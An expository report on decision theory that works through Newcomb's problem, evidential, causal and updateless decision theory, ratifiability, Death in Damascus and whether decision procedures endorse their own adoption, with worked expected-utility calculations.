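# Self-ratifying decision procedures in Newcomb problems and updateless decision theory

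## Newcomb's problem and the idea of a procedure that ratifies itself

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what its choices will lead to. Each rival theory is a procedure that takes the agent's options, beliefs and preferences and returns the options the agent may rationally take. An agent can also ask which procedure to use, and *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), following the philosopher Brian Skyrms, treats that question as another decision problem. A procedure is self-ratifying if, when the agent applies it to that problem, the options it returns include using that same procedure.

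The standard method of maximising expected utility (the average of the possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities) passes this test easily when nothing responds to how the agent chooses. The test becomes hard when someone has predicted the agent's choice and the payoff depends on the prediction. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, devised by the physicist William Newcomb.

### Two boxes and a predictor

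*Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969) was the first published discussion of the puzzle. An agent faces two boxes, a clear one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor studied the agent and forecast the choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing and left the box empty if it expected two-boxing. The predictor is right 99% of the time for both one-boxers and two-boxers. The agent knows all of this, and nothing it does now can change what is in the opaque box.

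| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells the agent to choose the act with the highest expected utility conditional on performing it:

$$V(a) = \sum_s P(s \mid a)\, u(a, s)$$

Here *a* is an act, *s* is a state of the world (the opaque box is full, or it is empty), and *u* is the payoff, on the simplifying assumption that every dollar is worth the same to the agent. One-boxing is strong evidence that the predictor expected one-boxing, so the probability of a full box is 0.99 given one-boxing and 0.01 given two-boxing:

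$$V(\text{one box}) = 0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 0.01 \times 0 = 990{,}000$$

$$V(\text{both boxes}) = 0.01 \times 1{,}001{,}000 + 0.99 \times 1{,}000 = 11{,}000$$

EDT therefore recommends one box, by a margin of $979,000.

Causal decision theory (CDT) tells the agent to choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act cannot cause. The philosopher David Lewis's version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* presents it, averages over hypotheses *k* about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on its acts:

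$$U(a) = \sum_k P(k)\, u(a, k)$$

The probabilities no longer vary with the act. The prediction lies in the past, so the agent has a single credence (degree of belief) *q* that the opaque box is full, and uses it for both options:

$$U(\text{one box}) = q \times 1{,}000{,}000$$

$$U(\text{both boxes}) = q \times 1{,}001{,}000 + (1 - q) \times 1{,}000 = q \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 1{,}000$$

Two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more whatever *q* is, so CDT recommends it whether the agent is almost sure of getting the million or has given up on it. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) summarise the contrast by saying that EDT picks the action with the best news value, while CDT picks the action with the best causal effect.

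The predictor need only be slightly better than chance, not 99% accurate, for EDT and CDT to conflict. If *R* is the predictor's accuracy, EDT favours one box whenever *R* × 1,000,000 exceeds 1,000 + (1 − *R*) × 1,000,000, which Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, reduces to *R* > 0.5005. The evidential argument for taking one box also requires that the predictor remain accurate given what the agent knows about itself. Neal discusses a story in which a philosophy graduate student knows that the predictor asked her only whether she was one, and that such students overwhelmingly take both boxes. She can work out that the opaque box is empty before she chooses, so her choice gives her no further evidence about its contents, and EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both.

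Nozick tried the problem on many friends and students. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) recounts that almost all of them found the answer obvious but disagreed about what it was. Neal says that fifty-seven years of argument have not produced a consensus, and he himself defends two-boxing for predictors that work from statistical patterns. One-boxers point out that agents who choose as they do end up rich. Causal decision theorists reply that the set-up rewards irrationality, and that each of those rich agents would have had $1,000 more if they had taken both boxes.

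A Newcomb problem, broadly defined, is any decision in which the payoff depends on a prediction of the agent's choice, or on something else that is correlated with the choice but not caused by it. A Prisoner's Dilemma between psychological twins is one example. Each of the two isolated players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Because they are twins, each one's cooperation is good evidence of the other's but does not cause it, so EDT recommends cooperating and CDT recommends defecting.

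Other cases make EDT look worse. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* describes a parasite that makes people fonder of cats. Petting a cat would therefore be evidence that a person is already infected, even if a vet has certified the cat free of the parasite. A person following EDT would leave such a cat alone, although petting it cannot infect anyone. So the $979,000 margin does not prove that conditioning on one's own act is the right way to choose in general.

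### Acts, policies and procedures

An act is something done on a single occasion, such as taking both boxes. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. The difference hardly matters in the original problem, because the agent sees nothing informative before it chooses. It does matter in a variant that MacDermott and colleagues also describe, where both boxes are clear and the predictor puts in the million if and only if it expects the agent to take one box on seeing the million there. A policy for this variant specifies what to do if the agent sees the million and what to do if it sees an empty box. A procedure, such as EDT or CDT, is more general still, because it is a method for arriving at acts or policies in whatever decisions the agent faces.

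An agent's prior is the set of beliefs it holds before the observations in question. Updating means revising those beliefs in light of what the agent observes. EDT and CDT ordinarily evaluate options by the revised beliefs, which makes them updateful. Once the agent sees the million, both theories recommend taking the second box too, because the choice cannot change the contents and no longer provides evidence about them.

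Under updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent responds to an observation in the way that is best according to the beliefs it held before the observation. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits the theory to Wei Dai. A UDT agent leaves the $1,000 behind even when it can see the million, because according to its prior, agents who would leave it are the ones likely to find a million there.

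### A choice that survives and a procedure that does not

The rest of this report discusses the stability of both single choices and procedures. A choice is ratifiable if it would still be best given the beliefs the agent would have on learning that it had decided on that choice. Self-ratification, as defined at the start, applies to procedures and means that a procedure permits its own adoption.

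Newcomb's problem suggests that it may be rational to adopt a way of choosing that leads to an irrational act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a position on which a rational person would prepare for the problem by cultivating a disposition to one-box, even though one-boxing is irrational when the moment comes. A causal decision theorist can consistently accept both claims.

The separation can occur without a predictor. *On choosing how to choose* (Pettigrew 2023) introduces it with a pair of bets on the weather. An agent uses Maximin, the rule of picking the option whose worst outcome is best, and faces the two bets in turn. In each, it can take 1 unit of utility for sure or gamble. The first gamble yields 3 units if it rains tomorrow and 0 if it stays dry, and the second yields 3 units if it stays dry and 0 if it rains. Judging each bet on its own, the agent takes the sure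 unit both times, because a worst case of 1 is better than a worst case of 0.

Each of these choices is still the best one under Maximin after the agent learns that it has made it. Learning that it has taken the sure unit gives the agent no information about tomorrow's weather, so the worst cases don't change. But if the same agent uses Maximin to choose a procedure for the pair of bets, it will reject Maximin. Maximin would bring in 2 units, while a procedure that gambled both times would bring in 3 whatever the weather, which is a better worst case. Maximin therefore does not ratify itself, even though both of the choices it produces are ratifiable.

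### What has to be settled before the test has an answer

Small changes to the story reverse that verdict, so we can't say whether this procedure ratifies itself until we specify four things.

Whether a procedure endorses itself depends first on which problems the agent expects to face. Suppose the agent will face only one of the two bets and does not know which. Maximin now guarantees 1 unit, while the gambling procedure might yield nothing, so Maximin endorses itself. *Choosing How to Choose*, by Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek, makes the general point that a theory's advice about how to choose depends on how likely the agent thinks it is to face various decisions. Any charge that a theory undermines itself therefore assumes that the agent expects certain problems, and a defender of the theory can ask why anyone should expect them.

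The available alternatives matter just as much. In the example with both bets, the only alternative to Maximin might be a procedure that gambles on rain in the first bet and takes the sure unit in the second. That procedure yields 4 units if it rains and 1 if it doesn't. Its worst case is below the 2 units Maximin guarantees, so an agent using Maximin would keep it. Demski and colleagues build this dependence into their definition of trust over time. An agent trusts its later self if it does not prefer to modify that later self, and they note that such a claim makes sense only relative to a specific space of possible modifications.

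Which procedure a decision rule recommends can also depend on when the agent adopts it. Before the first bet, Maximin recommends the procedure that gambles twice. Once the agent has taken its first sure unit, Maximin no longer recommends switching, because a second sure unit brings the total to 2, while gambling on the second bet alone leaves the agent with 1 if it rains. Timing matters much more in Newcomb problems, because an agent can cause a different prediction only if it changes its procedure before the predictor examines it. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* therefore specifies the time *t* at which the agent modifies itself when it describes what CDT would have an agent become.

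Finally, the verdict on a decision procedure depends on the beliefs used to judge it. In *Choosing from a point of view*, Pettigrew (2025) describes an agent who must accept or refuse a bet that pays £10 if a tennis player wins, at a price she does not yet know. Suppose that any price from £0 to £10 is equally likely and that her credence in a win is 1/3, so she would accept at any price below £3.33. Her friend also maximises expected utility but has a credence of 1/2, and so would accept at any price below £5. If the friend decides for her, there is a one in six chance that the price falls between £3.33 and £5, in which case the friend overpays by 83p on average, by her estimate. She therefore expects to lose about 14p by letting the friend decide, and the friend would expect to lose the same amount by letting her decide.

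Someone comparing procedures from outside might prefer to judge them by the true frequencies and ignore what either agent believes. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) ranks theories by the utility they actually bring. Its results assume that the beliefs determining agents' choices are correct, and that the theory an agent follows affects its payoff only through the act it selects. The second assumption is a form of what the UDT literature calls a fairness assumption, namely that payoffs depend on what an agent does or would do, and not on how it reaches that choice. Without some such assumption, a world could penalize agents merely for using a given procedure, whatever that procedure was.

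### Weak and strong self-ratification

A procedure is weakly self-ratifying if no available alternative is better by its own standard, and strongly self-ratifying if every alternative is worse by that standard.

The weak form can be very easy to satisfy. As Pettigrew observes, a rule that permits every option permits its own use, but nobody would call it a good theory of choice. Maximin satisfies the weak form almost as easily if the agent thinks it might face any decision problem. Some of those problems have a state in which every option has the lowest possible payoff, so every procedure has the same worst case. Maximin therefore ranks them all equally, and an agent using it would be as content to switch to another procedure as to keep its own.

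The woman with the tennis bet is in a different position. Maximising expected utility with a credence of 1/3 is, by her lights, the only permissible way to make the decision, since anyone with another threshold loses her money on average. That is strong self-ratification, with one qualification that applies everywhere. If only choices affect payoffs, a procedure that would choose exactly as hers does in every problem she expects must tie with it. "Everything else" can only mean procedures whose choices differ where it counts. (Pettigrew's own "strongly self-recommending" means something else: every way of picking among the options a theory permits is itself permissible by that theory. Rivals may still do equally well.)

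The theorems that Demski and colleagues prove about UDT are of the weak kind. They show that UDT does not strictly prefer to modify itself, but it may still be indifferent between modifying itself and not.

The case for demanding even weak self-ratification starts from an intuition stated in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), that one would expect the correct decision theory to endorse its own use. Expected utility theory meets this demand in its textbook form, where the states of the world, such as whether it rains tomorrow, are independent of what the agent chooses. Newcomb problems lack this independence. Pettigrew's 2023 paper leaves the causal and evidential versions of the theory to future work. In his 2025 lecture, he raises the worry that every available theory of rational choice may undermine itself when acts and states depend on each other.

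## Whether a choice still looks best once it has been made

Philosophers first tried to deal with that dependence between acts and states at the level of single choices. Richard Jeffrey, who set out evidential decision theory in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), wanted his theory to imply, as causal theorists held, that a rational agent takes both boxes, but he didn't want to add causation to it. In the second edition (1983), he tried to do this by requiring that a rational decision be ratifiable.

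### Deciding on an act and performing it

Jeffrey's requirement distinguishes the final decision to perform an act from performing it. People usually do what they have decided to do, but an agent that has decided to take one box may still take both through a slip of the hand or a lapse of attention. The agent only has to find this conceivable.

To test an act *A*, the agent supposes that it has finally decided on *A*. It adopts the beliefs it would have in that case and asks which performance would then look best. Writing *D*<sub>A</sub> for the final decision to perform *A*, the decision is ratifiable if

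$$V(A \mid D_A) \ge V(B \mid D_A) \quad \text{for every available act } B$$

where

$$V(B \mid D_A) = \sum_s P(s \mid B, D_A)\, u(B, s)$$

In Newcomb's problem, suppose that the predictor forecast the agent's decision and ignored possible slips in carrying it out. The opaque box is then full with probability 0.99 if the agent has decided to take one box and 0.01 if it has decided to take both, whichever boxes it actually takes.

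| | Performs one-boxing | Performs two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Has decided to one-box | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| Has decided to two-box | $10,000 | $11,000 |

If the agent has decided to one-box, performing two-boxing is worth $991,000 and performing one-boxing is worth $990,000, so one-boxing fails the test. If the agent has decided to two-box, the values are $11,000 and $10,000, so two-boxing passes. Two-boxing is the only ratifiable decision, and Jeffrey's amended theory recommends it. The amended theory compares only figures within a row. Unamended EDT compares the $990,000 in one row with the $11,000 in the other, which gives its $979,000 margin in favor of one-boxing.

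All of this depends on the prediction tracking the agent's decision rather than its performance. Suppose instead that the predictor scans the agent's nervous system and forecasts what the hand will do, slips included. An agent that decides on one box but takes both will then probably get an empty box and $1,000. Given a decision to one-box, taking both boxes has an expected value of only $11,000, so one-boxing passes the test. Two-boxing now fails, because an agent that decided on both boxes but slipped and took only one could expect $990,000.

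A very weak link between performance and prediction is enough to reverse the result. If an agent who has decided to one-box takes both boxes instead, she gains a sure $1,000 but loses, in expectation, $1,000,000 multiplied by the resulting drop in the probability of a full box. One-boxing therefore becomes ratifiable as soon as that drop reaches 0.001. Nothing in Jeffrey's formula rules out a drop of that size, and the natural reason for ignoring it is the causal theorist's reason, that taking both boxes cannot cause the prediction. James Joyce, a defender of CDT, has argued on similar lines that valid arguments from ratifiability presuppose causal decision theory.

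Jeffrey came to see his own proposal as problematic, and later argued that Newcomb problems are not really decisions. He argued that an agent with such strong evidence that its acts are correlated with the state of the world can't regard its choice as a cause of what happens, and so can't see itself as choosing freely. Joyce replied that a deliberating agent's beliefs about what it will do depend on its own choosing, and can outweigh any correlation it knew of beforehand.

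*Metatickles and Ratificationism* (Jordan Howard Sobel, 1986) classed Jeffrey's requirement as a conservative revision of evidential theory, in contrast to the radical revisionists' view that only causal theories get every Newcomb-like case right. Causal decision theorists also adopted ratifiability, in a version that does not need slips. As Schwarz presents it in *Back to ratificationism?*, the agent supposes it has made a choice, revises its beliefs about the prediction once, and then holds them fixed while it compares the causal expected utilities of the alternatives. The rest of this section uses this version.

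### Knowing one's own motives

Some evidential theorists thought their theory needed no amendment, because a self-aware agent would never face the correlation that causes the trouble. Their argument is known as the tickle defence, and its usual illustration is a medical story. In Schwarz's *Realistic Newcomb Problems*, a discussion of work by the evidential decision theorist Arif Ahmed, the agent believes that smoking does not cause lung cancer. A gene variant causes both, by separate mechanisms. The agent slightly prefers to smoke and strongly prefers not to get cancer. As in the story of the cat parasite, EDT appears to advise against an act that is only evidence of the harm, and almost everyone agrees that this is bad advice.

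The defence starts from how the gene leads people to smoke. Suppose it produces a craving. Half the population has the craving, and 80% of those people smoke, compared with 20% of the rest. The risk of cancer is 30% with the craving and 5% without it, whether or not the person smokes. Someone who knows only these figures would calculate a 25% risk given that she smokes and a 10% risk given that she abstains. If smoking adds 1 unit of utility and cancer subtracts 100, the expected utility is −24 for smoking and −10 for abstaining.

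But she can also notice whether she has the craving. If she has it, her risk is 30% whatever she chooses, so the expected value is −29 for smoking and −30 for abstaining. Smoking is now the better choice under EDT, as it already was under CDT. The craving "screens off" the act from the disease, meaning that once she knows about the craving, the act gives her no further evidence about the disease.

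Newcomb's problem has no obvious craving for the agent to notice, but Ellery Eells proposed that a rational agent's knowledge of its own beliefs and desires, which he called a metatickle, always serves the same purpose. Huttegger (2023) sets out the argument in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*: a rational agent's choice depends on its beliefs and desires, so whatever allows the predictor to forecast the choice must influence the agent through them. An agent that knows its own beliefs and desires therefore already knows everything its act could reveal about the prediction. Conditional on the metatickle, the opaque box is as likely to be full if the agent takes both boxes as if it takes one, so EDT recommends taking both.

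This requires a great deal of self-knowledge. But according to its summary on PhilPeople, *Decision Theory without Luminosity* (2023) starts from the observation that people are not perfectly reliable at identifying their own credences, utilities and available acts. An agent that misreads its motives may still learn something about the prediction from what it does.

There is also a dispute about whether the defence solves Newcomb's problem or changes it. Neal requires the predictor to remain accurate even given what a participant knows about the progress of her own deliberation, such as an initial inclination towards one box. No metatickle can then screen off the prediction. A defender of Eells has to reply that a rational, self-aware agent could not be in that situation, but then the defence gives no guidance to an agent who is in it.

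Easwaran, Levinstein and Shear (2026) write in *Tickles, iteration, and habits* that EDT recommends one box and CDT recommends two only "at first pass", because real instances of the problem have features that complicate both analyses. Over a few variations of the problem, they compare the two theories with functional decision theory, which recommends the output of the agent's decision procedure that would lead to the best results. It recommends one box in some variations and two in others. A standard statement of the problem has to exclude a lot to keep the verdicts clear. Neal's conditions, for example, also require that participants have no interest in how anyone will predict them in future, which probably means that nobody plays twice.

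### Whether reflection leads an evidential agent to two boxes

An agent that has perfect self-knowledge at the end of deliberation still has to reach that state, and its beliefs change along the way. Huttegger faults Eells and Jeffrey for leaving this process vague. Jeffrey said that an agent acts on the credences and desires it has when deliberation ends, but he did not say how these arise from its initial credences and desires.

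In Brian Skyrms's model, the agent begins with some probability *q* that it will take both boxes. It calculates which act currently has the higher expected utility and becomes a little more confident that it will choose that act. Since its choice is evidence about the prediction, this shift can change the expected utilities, so the agent calculates again. Under this rule, which Huttegger calls Skyrms's law of motion, *q* rises while two-boxing has the higher expected utility, falls while one-boxing does, and stays the same when they tie.

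Whether an evidential agent ends up two-boxing depends on how much more probable a full box is given one-boxing than given two-boxing. One-boxing has the higher expected utility under EDT whenever this difference exceeds 0.001. If deliberation leaves the difference at 0.98, the agent becomes increasingly confident that it will one-box.

The metatickle idea implies that the gap should close as the agent gets to know its own mind. Skyrms modeled this by assuming that the gap shrinks continuously to zero as *q* approaches 0 or 1, and showed that even this does not reliably lead to two-boxing. For example, suppose the gap is 3.92 × *q*(1 − *q*), which is 0.98 when the agent is evenly undecided and zero when it is certain. An undecided agent sees one-boxing as far better, so *q* falls. The gap shrinks as *q* falls, reaching 0.001 when *q* is about 0.00026. There the two acts tie and deliberation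 stops, with the agent 99.97% sure that it will take one box.

That resting point is stable. If *q* drops lower, the gap becomes so small that two-boxing looks better and *q* rises again. Certainty of two-boxing is also stable, but in this example only an agent that was already more than 99.97% sure of two-boxing would reach it, because other agents have almost decided by the time they know what they will choose.

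Huttegger's remedy is to drop an assumption he traces to Jeffrey and Eells, that self-knowledge becomes complete as the agent becomes nearly certain what it will do. Suppose instead that the gap closes with time spent in reflection, even while the agent remains undecided. Once the gap falls below 0.001, two-boxing looks better at every value of *q*, and the agent moves towards it under Skyrms's law. Huttegger argues that plausible models of deliberation reconcile EDT with CDT in this way. He calls the proposal modest because the two theories still conflict when an agent doubts that its deliberation will fully control what it does.

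If the reconciliation works, EDT no longer recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. It also inherits CDT's problems in other cases, because an agent whose acts give it no evidence about states will evaluate those acts exactly as a causal decision theorist does. The most serious of these problems arises when no act is ratifiable.

### Death in Damascus

Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced the standard case in 1978. A man in Damascus learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. Death works from an appointment book, written in advance from a highly reliable prediction of where the man will be. The man can stay in Damascus or travel to Aleppo. He will die if he is in the city where Death is waiting and survive otherwise.

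Let survival be worth 10 and death 0, and let the journey to Aleppo cost 1. If *a* is the man's credence that Death waits in Aleppo, the causal expected utilities are

$$U(\text{stay}) = 10a$$

$$U(\text{go}) = 10(1 - a) - 1 = 9 - 10a$$

| Credence that Death waits in Aleppo | Stay in Damascus | Go to Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 7 |
| 0.45 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.7 | 7 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | −1 |

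For simplicity, we assume that Death's predictions are certain to be correct. If the man decides to stay, he learns that Death is in Damascus, and the top row applies: going is worth 9 and staying is worth nothing. If he decides to go, he learns that Death is in Aleppo, and the bottom row applies: staying is worth 10 and going is worth −1. Neither decision is ratifiable. Unlike in Newcomb's problem, CDT's recommendation here depends on what the agent believes about the prediction, and following the recommendation changes that belief. The two options tie only when his credence that Death is in Aleppo is 0.45.

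EDT has no such difficulty. Staying means dying in Damascus, which is worth 0, and going means dying in Aleppo after a tiring journey, which is worth −1, so the man stays. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) build new problems of this type and argue that EDT gets them right and CDT gets them wrong, although they think other problems are decisive counterexamples to EDT. They use the failures of both theories to argue for functional decision theory. A causal theorist will answer that the man should not be content to stay, because once he has decided to, he believes that Aleppo is safe and that nothing he does can move Death there.

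### Tossing a coin

One way out is to add randomized choices to the man's options. He could go to Aleppo with probability 0.45 and stay in Damascus with probability 0.55. Suppose Death predicts him by simulating the whole procedure with a separate random draw, so Death knows the odds but not the result of the man's own draw. Once the man has settled on this mixture, his credence that Death waits in Aleppo is 0.45. Staying and going are then both worth 4.5, and so is any mixture of them. No alternative is better, so the mixed choice is ratifiable, and he has a 49.5% chance of living.

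Joyce and Gibbard made this argument in general form. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, illustrate it with Matching Pennies, a game in which two players each show heads or tails, one winning if the coins match and the other if they differ. If the players can predict each other accurately, the one who wants a match and plans on heads has evidence that the opponent will play tails, and so wishes it had planned on tails. Neither face ratifies itself, but flipping the coin does. (Equilibrium between several agents raises further questions, which belong with procedures that respond to each other.)

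Mixed choices are ratifiable only in the weak sense. CDT values an independent coin toss at the average of the values of the acts it might lead to, so the toss can never be worth more than the best of those acts. The man's mixture can therefore do no better than tie with staying and with going, which it does. If the coin lands for Aleppo, he has no reason to prefer either going or staying.

The solution also depends on Death being unable to predict the coin toss. If Death can predict it, then when the coin lands on Aleppo, the man learns that Death is there, and he is back in the bottom row of the table. The mixture is then worth −0.45 on average, less than the 0 he gets by staying put. One can also stipulate that Death punishes anyone who randomises, or that the man has no coin and cannot choose at random without one.

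### Coming to rest undecided

Skyrms's model of deliberation offers an account that does not need a coin. In this model, the man's credence that Death waits in Aleppo matches his own probability of going there. If he starts evenly undecided, staying is worth 5 and going is worth 4, so he leans a little more towards staying. He then thinks Death is slightly more likely to be in Damascus, which makes staying less attractive. The process slows and settles at a probability of 0.45 for going. If he started at 0.2, going would be worth 7 and staying 2, and his probability of going would rise to 0.45.

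The agent must adjust its beliefs in small steps, because if it became completely convinced by every calculation, it would alternate forever between certainty of staying and certainty of going. Adjusting gradually brings it to an equilibrium, where its beliefs about its own choice give it no reason to revise them further.

Philosophers disagree about what the equilibrium amounts to. Frank Arntzenius holds that rational deliberation should end in a certain distribution of credence over the acts, and his theory doesn't specify which act follows. For Joyce, the agent is entitled to act once he reaches the equilibrium. Huttegger describes Joyce's requirement as one of full information, on which a fully rational decision has to come from a maximally informed state of mind. A man who acts on his first calculation has neglected evidence from his own reasoning. At the equilibrium of 0.45 he has used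 all of that evidence, the options tie, and he may pick either.

On Joyce's view, then, CDT permits both acts in Death in Damascus, but this does not make either act ratifiable. A man who reaches the tie at 0.45, picks Aleppo and then notices himself packing has new evidence that Death is in Aleppo, which counts against going. Joyce has to explain why the man may stop deliberating at the tie and need not start again when he notices himself packing.

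Schwarz likes Skyrms's picture but has other reservations about it. In the model, an agent who discovers that one act has higher expected utility must become very slightly more confident of performing it, and Schwarz asks why that is the rational response. It is also unclear how large the change should be and what else should change with it. Skyrms tentatively uses Jeffrey conditioning, a rule that changes the probabilities of some propositions (here, the acts) without changing any probabilities conditional on them. Schwarz reports that this can lead to implausible results.

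### Rules that fall silent and rules that choose badly

Before these dynamic models, a popular proposal in the early 1980s was to add ratifiability to CDT as a constraint, so that an agent would choose the ratifiable option with the highest expected utility. Schwarz tests this rule on an example with very uneven stakes. An agent may open a black box or a white box. If the predictor expected the black box, she put $1,000,000 in the white one and $2 in the black one. If she expected the white box, she put $1,000 in the black one and $1 in the white one.

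An undecided agent who gives each prediction a probability of one half values the white box at $500,000.50 and the black box at $501. But if she decides on the white box, she becomes almost certain that it holds $1 and the black box $1,000. If she decides on the black box, she becomes almost certain that it holds $2 and the white box $1,000,000. Without mixed options, neither choice is ratifiable, so the rule recommends neither. Schwarz considers this a defect but perhaps a tolerable one, since every existing decision theory makes no recommendation in some problems, such as those where the expected utilities are undefined.

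He takes a second objection, from Skyrms, more seriously. It adds an option of opening neither box and receiving one cent, and the predictor leaves both boxes empty if she foresees that choice. An agent who decides to open neither box will believe that both are empty, so the cent will seem the best available outcome. This makes opening neither box ratifiable, and since no other option is, the constrained rule requires it. Yet the agent could have been sure of at least a dollar by opening either box. An option can therefore be ratifiable merely because choosing it is evidence that the alternatives are worthless.

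Equilibrium models have a milder form of the problem, because the result of deliberation can depend on where it starts. An agent that is almost completely certain of opening neither box will end up taking the cent. In this example it would have to be extraordinarily certain, since even one chance in a hundred million that the predictor foresaw the black box gives the white box an expected value of a cent. But Schwarz points out that it is easy to construct problems in which an agent that starts out indifferent between all its options settles on an inferior equilibrium.

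For the two boxes, Skyrms's dynamics lead to indecision that leans heavily towards white. The options tie when the probability of choosing white is about 0.999. If the prediction follows the same odds, each box is then worth about $999, far more than the $1 or $2 the agent could expect after deciding firmly on either. Schwarz first defends indecision as the proper attitude for such an agent, then suggests that it may itself be one of the options.

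His argument uses the journey from Damascus. Someone considering whether to go to Aleppo should take into account the consequences of deciding to go, which include having to hire a horse, pack some clothes and tell his friends, and the possibility that he will set out and never arrive. Deliberation is therefore more accurately described as selecting between decisions than between journeys. If the options are states of decision, it is natural to include states of partial decision, which behave like mixtures.

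Ratifiability looks much better if mixtures always count as options. The agent with two boxes has exactly one ratifiable option, the state of indecision at 0.999. The agent who can also decline both has two, and Schwarz's rule is to take the ratifiable option with the highest expected utility given that the agent takes it. That rule immediately chooses $999 over one cent, regardless of where the agent's deliberation started. Schwarz is not entirely convinced by his own proposal. It is still unclear what an agent should do if the predictor severely punishes indecision, or if the agent dislikes being undecided.

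An evidential theorist may find this apparatus unnecessary. On EDT, the agent should open the black box, since $2 is better than $1. Schwarz objects that as this agent reaches for the black box, it knows that the white one almost certainly holds a million dollars, and that a well-informed adviser would tell it to take the white one. He admits that this objection won't persuade anyone who thinks one-boxing is right, because it repeats the argument for two-boxing. In his textbook, *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, he also acknowledges a problem for causal theorists, who have to say that rational agents sometimes choose an act when a more desirable one is available. He grants that the evidential account looks more plausible on the face of it.

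### The psychopath button

Andy Egan used the same kind of instability in 2007 to argue that CDT gives wrong answers rather than no answer. In his best-known example, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would prefer a world without them and thinks he is probably not one himself. But he is confident that only a psychopath would press the button, and he would much rather live among psychopaths than die.

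Suppose pressing the button is worth 10 if Paul is not a psychopath and −90 if he is, and refraining is worth 0. If his initial credence that he is a psychopath is 0.05, pressing has an expected value of 5 under CDT, so by that theory he should press. Most people who hear the story think he should not. If deciding to press would raise his credence to 0.95, the expected value of pressing would fall to −85, so pressing is not ratifiable. Refraining is not ratifiable either, because deciding to refrain would make him slightly more confident that he is not a psychopath. If his credence fell to 0.04, pressing would have an expected value of 6, which is higher than the 0 from refraining.

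An equilibrium theorist replies that Paul should not act on his first calculation. If he keeps deliberating, he will settle on a credence of 0.1, where pressing and refraining tie. He is then no longer required to press, but he is still permitted to, which will not satisfy anyone who finds pressing plainly irrational.

*Egan and Agents* looks for a solution on the evidential side. It proposes taking a feature that matters to the agent and correlates with its acts but does not causally depend on them, and holding that feature fixed as a hypothesis. In Newcomb's problem the feature is the prediction. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 under either hypothesis, so the test shows that EDT's preference for one box is misleading. In Paul's case the feature is whether he is a psychopath. Pressing is better if he is not and refraining is better if he is, so there is no verdict common to both hypotheses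 that EDT's advice could contradict.

### Newcomb insurance

A more recent dispute concerns a variant with two competing stable decisions. Arif Ahmed described "Newcomb insurance" in 2014 as a sequence of choices, and Neal returned to it in August 2026. In a simplified version with invented amounts, the agent chooses its boxes as usual and then, before opening any, bets $2,000 at even odds on whether the predictor was right.

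Whatever the agent has chosen by then, it will be 99% sure that the predictor foresaw it, so it will bet that the predictor was right. It can anticipate this when it chooses the boxes. If *q* is its credence that the opaque box is full, the two courses of action are worth

$$U(\text{one box, then bet}) = 1{,}002{,}000\,q - 2{,}000\,(1 - q)$$

$$U(\text{both boxes, then bet}) = 999{,}000\,q + 3{,}000\,(1 - q)$$

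One-boxing is better when *q* is above 0.625, and two-boxing is better below that. The bet has made one-boxing ratifiable. An agent that decides on one box has a *q* of 0.99 and values one-boxing at $991,960, against $989,040 for taking both. An agent that decides on both boxes has a *q* of 0.01 and values two-boxing at $12,960, against $8,040 for taking one. Each decision looks best once made, so both are stable equilibria. The tie at 0.625 is an unstable equilibrium, because any small inclination either way grows. An agent that begins with *q* at 0.5 ends up two-boxing, with a value of $12,960.

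This is awkward for a causal theorist. The obvious way to choose between two ratifiable decisions is Schwarz's rule, which compares what each is worth given that the agent makes it. That rule picks one-boxing, by $991,960 to $12,960. But CDT rejects the same comparison between rows in the original problem, where it favoured one-boxing by $990,000 to $11,000. The bet also exposes a conflict between the agent's earlier and later evaluations. Taking both boxes and betting that the predictor was wrong would pay $1,000 more than taking one box and betting that she was right, whether the opaque box is full or empty. The agent can see this in advance, but can also see that it will not place that bet when the time comes.

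Neal first asks whether anyone could really face such a problem. He argues that ordinary statistical prediction can produce the standard Newcomb problem but not the insurance variant, which needs a "fantastic" predictor that simulates the participant's thoughts. If a good enough simulation would be conscious, as functionalists hold, a participant can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulated one.

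Such doubt changes what her choice can cause. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that she is the simulation, and that she cares about what the real participant receives. Taking one box then has an even chance of putting $1,000,000 in the opaque box and an even chance of costing $1,000, so CDT favours it by $499,500. Neal concludes that CDT recommends one box when the predictor works by simulation. He also shows that she may do best to choose at random if the predictor runs several somewhat unreliable simulations. He accepts that applying CDT to the insurance variant may lead to instability, but argues that reasonable ways of resolving it produce a sensible decision.

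## Asking a decision theory which decision theory to use

Ratifiability tests one choice at a time. To test a whole decision theory similarly, an agent has to count theories among its options. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) quotes a 1982 passage in which Brian Skyrms proposed this. Skyrms called a sequence of decision problems a "world", and the question of which theory to use for it the "world decision problem". A theory may recommend itself for some worlds and a conflicting theory for others.

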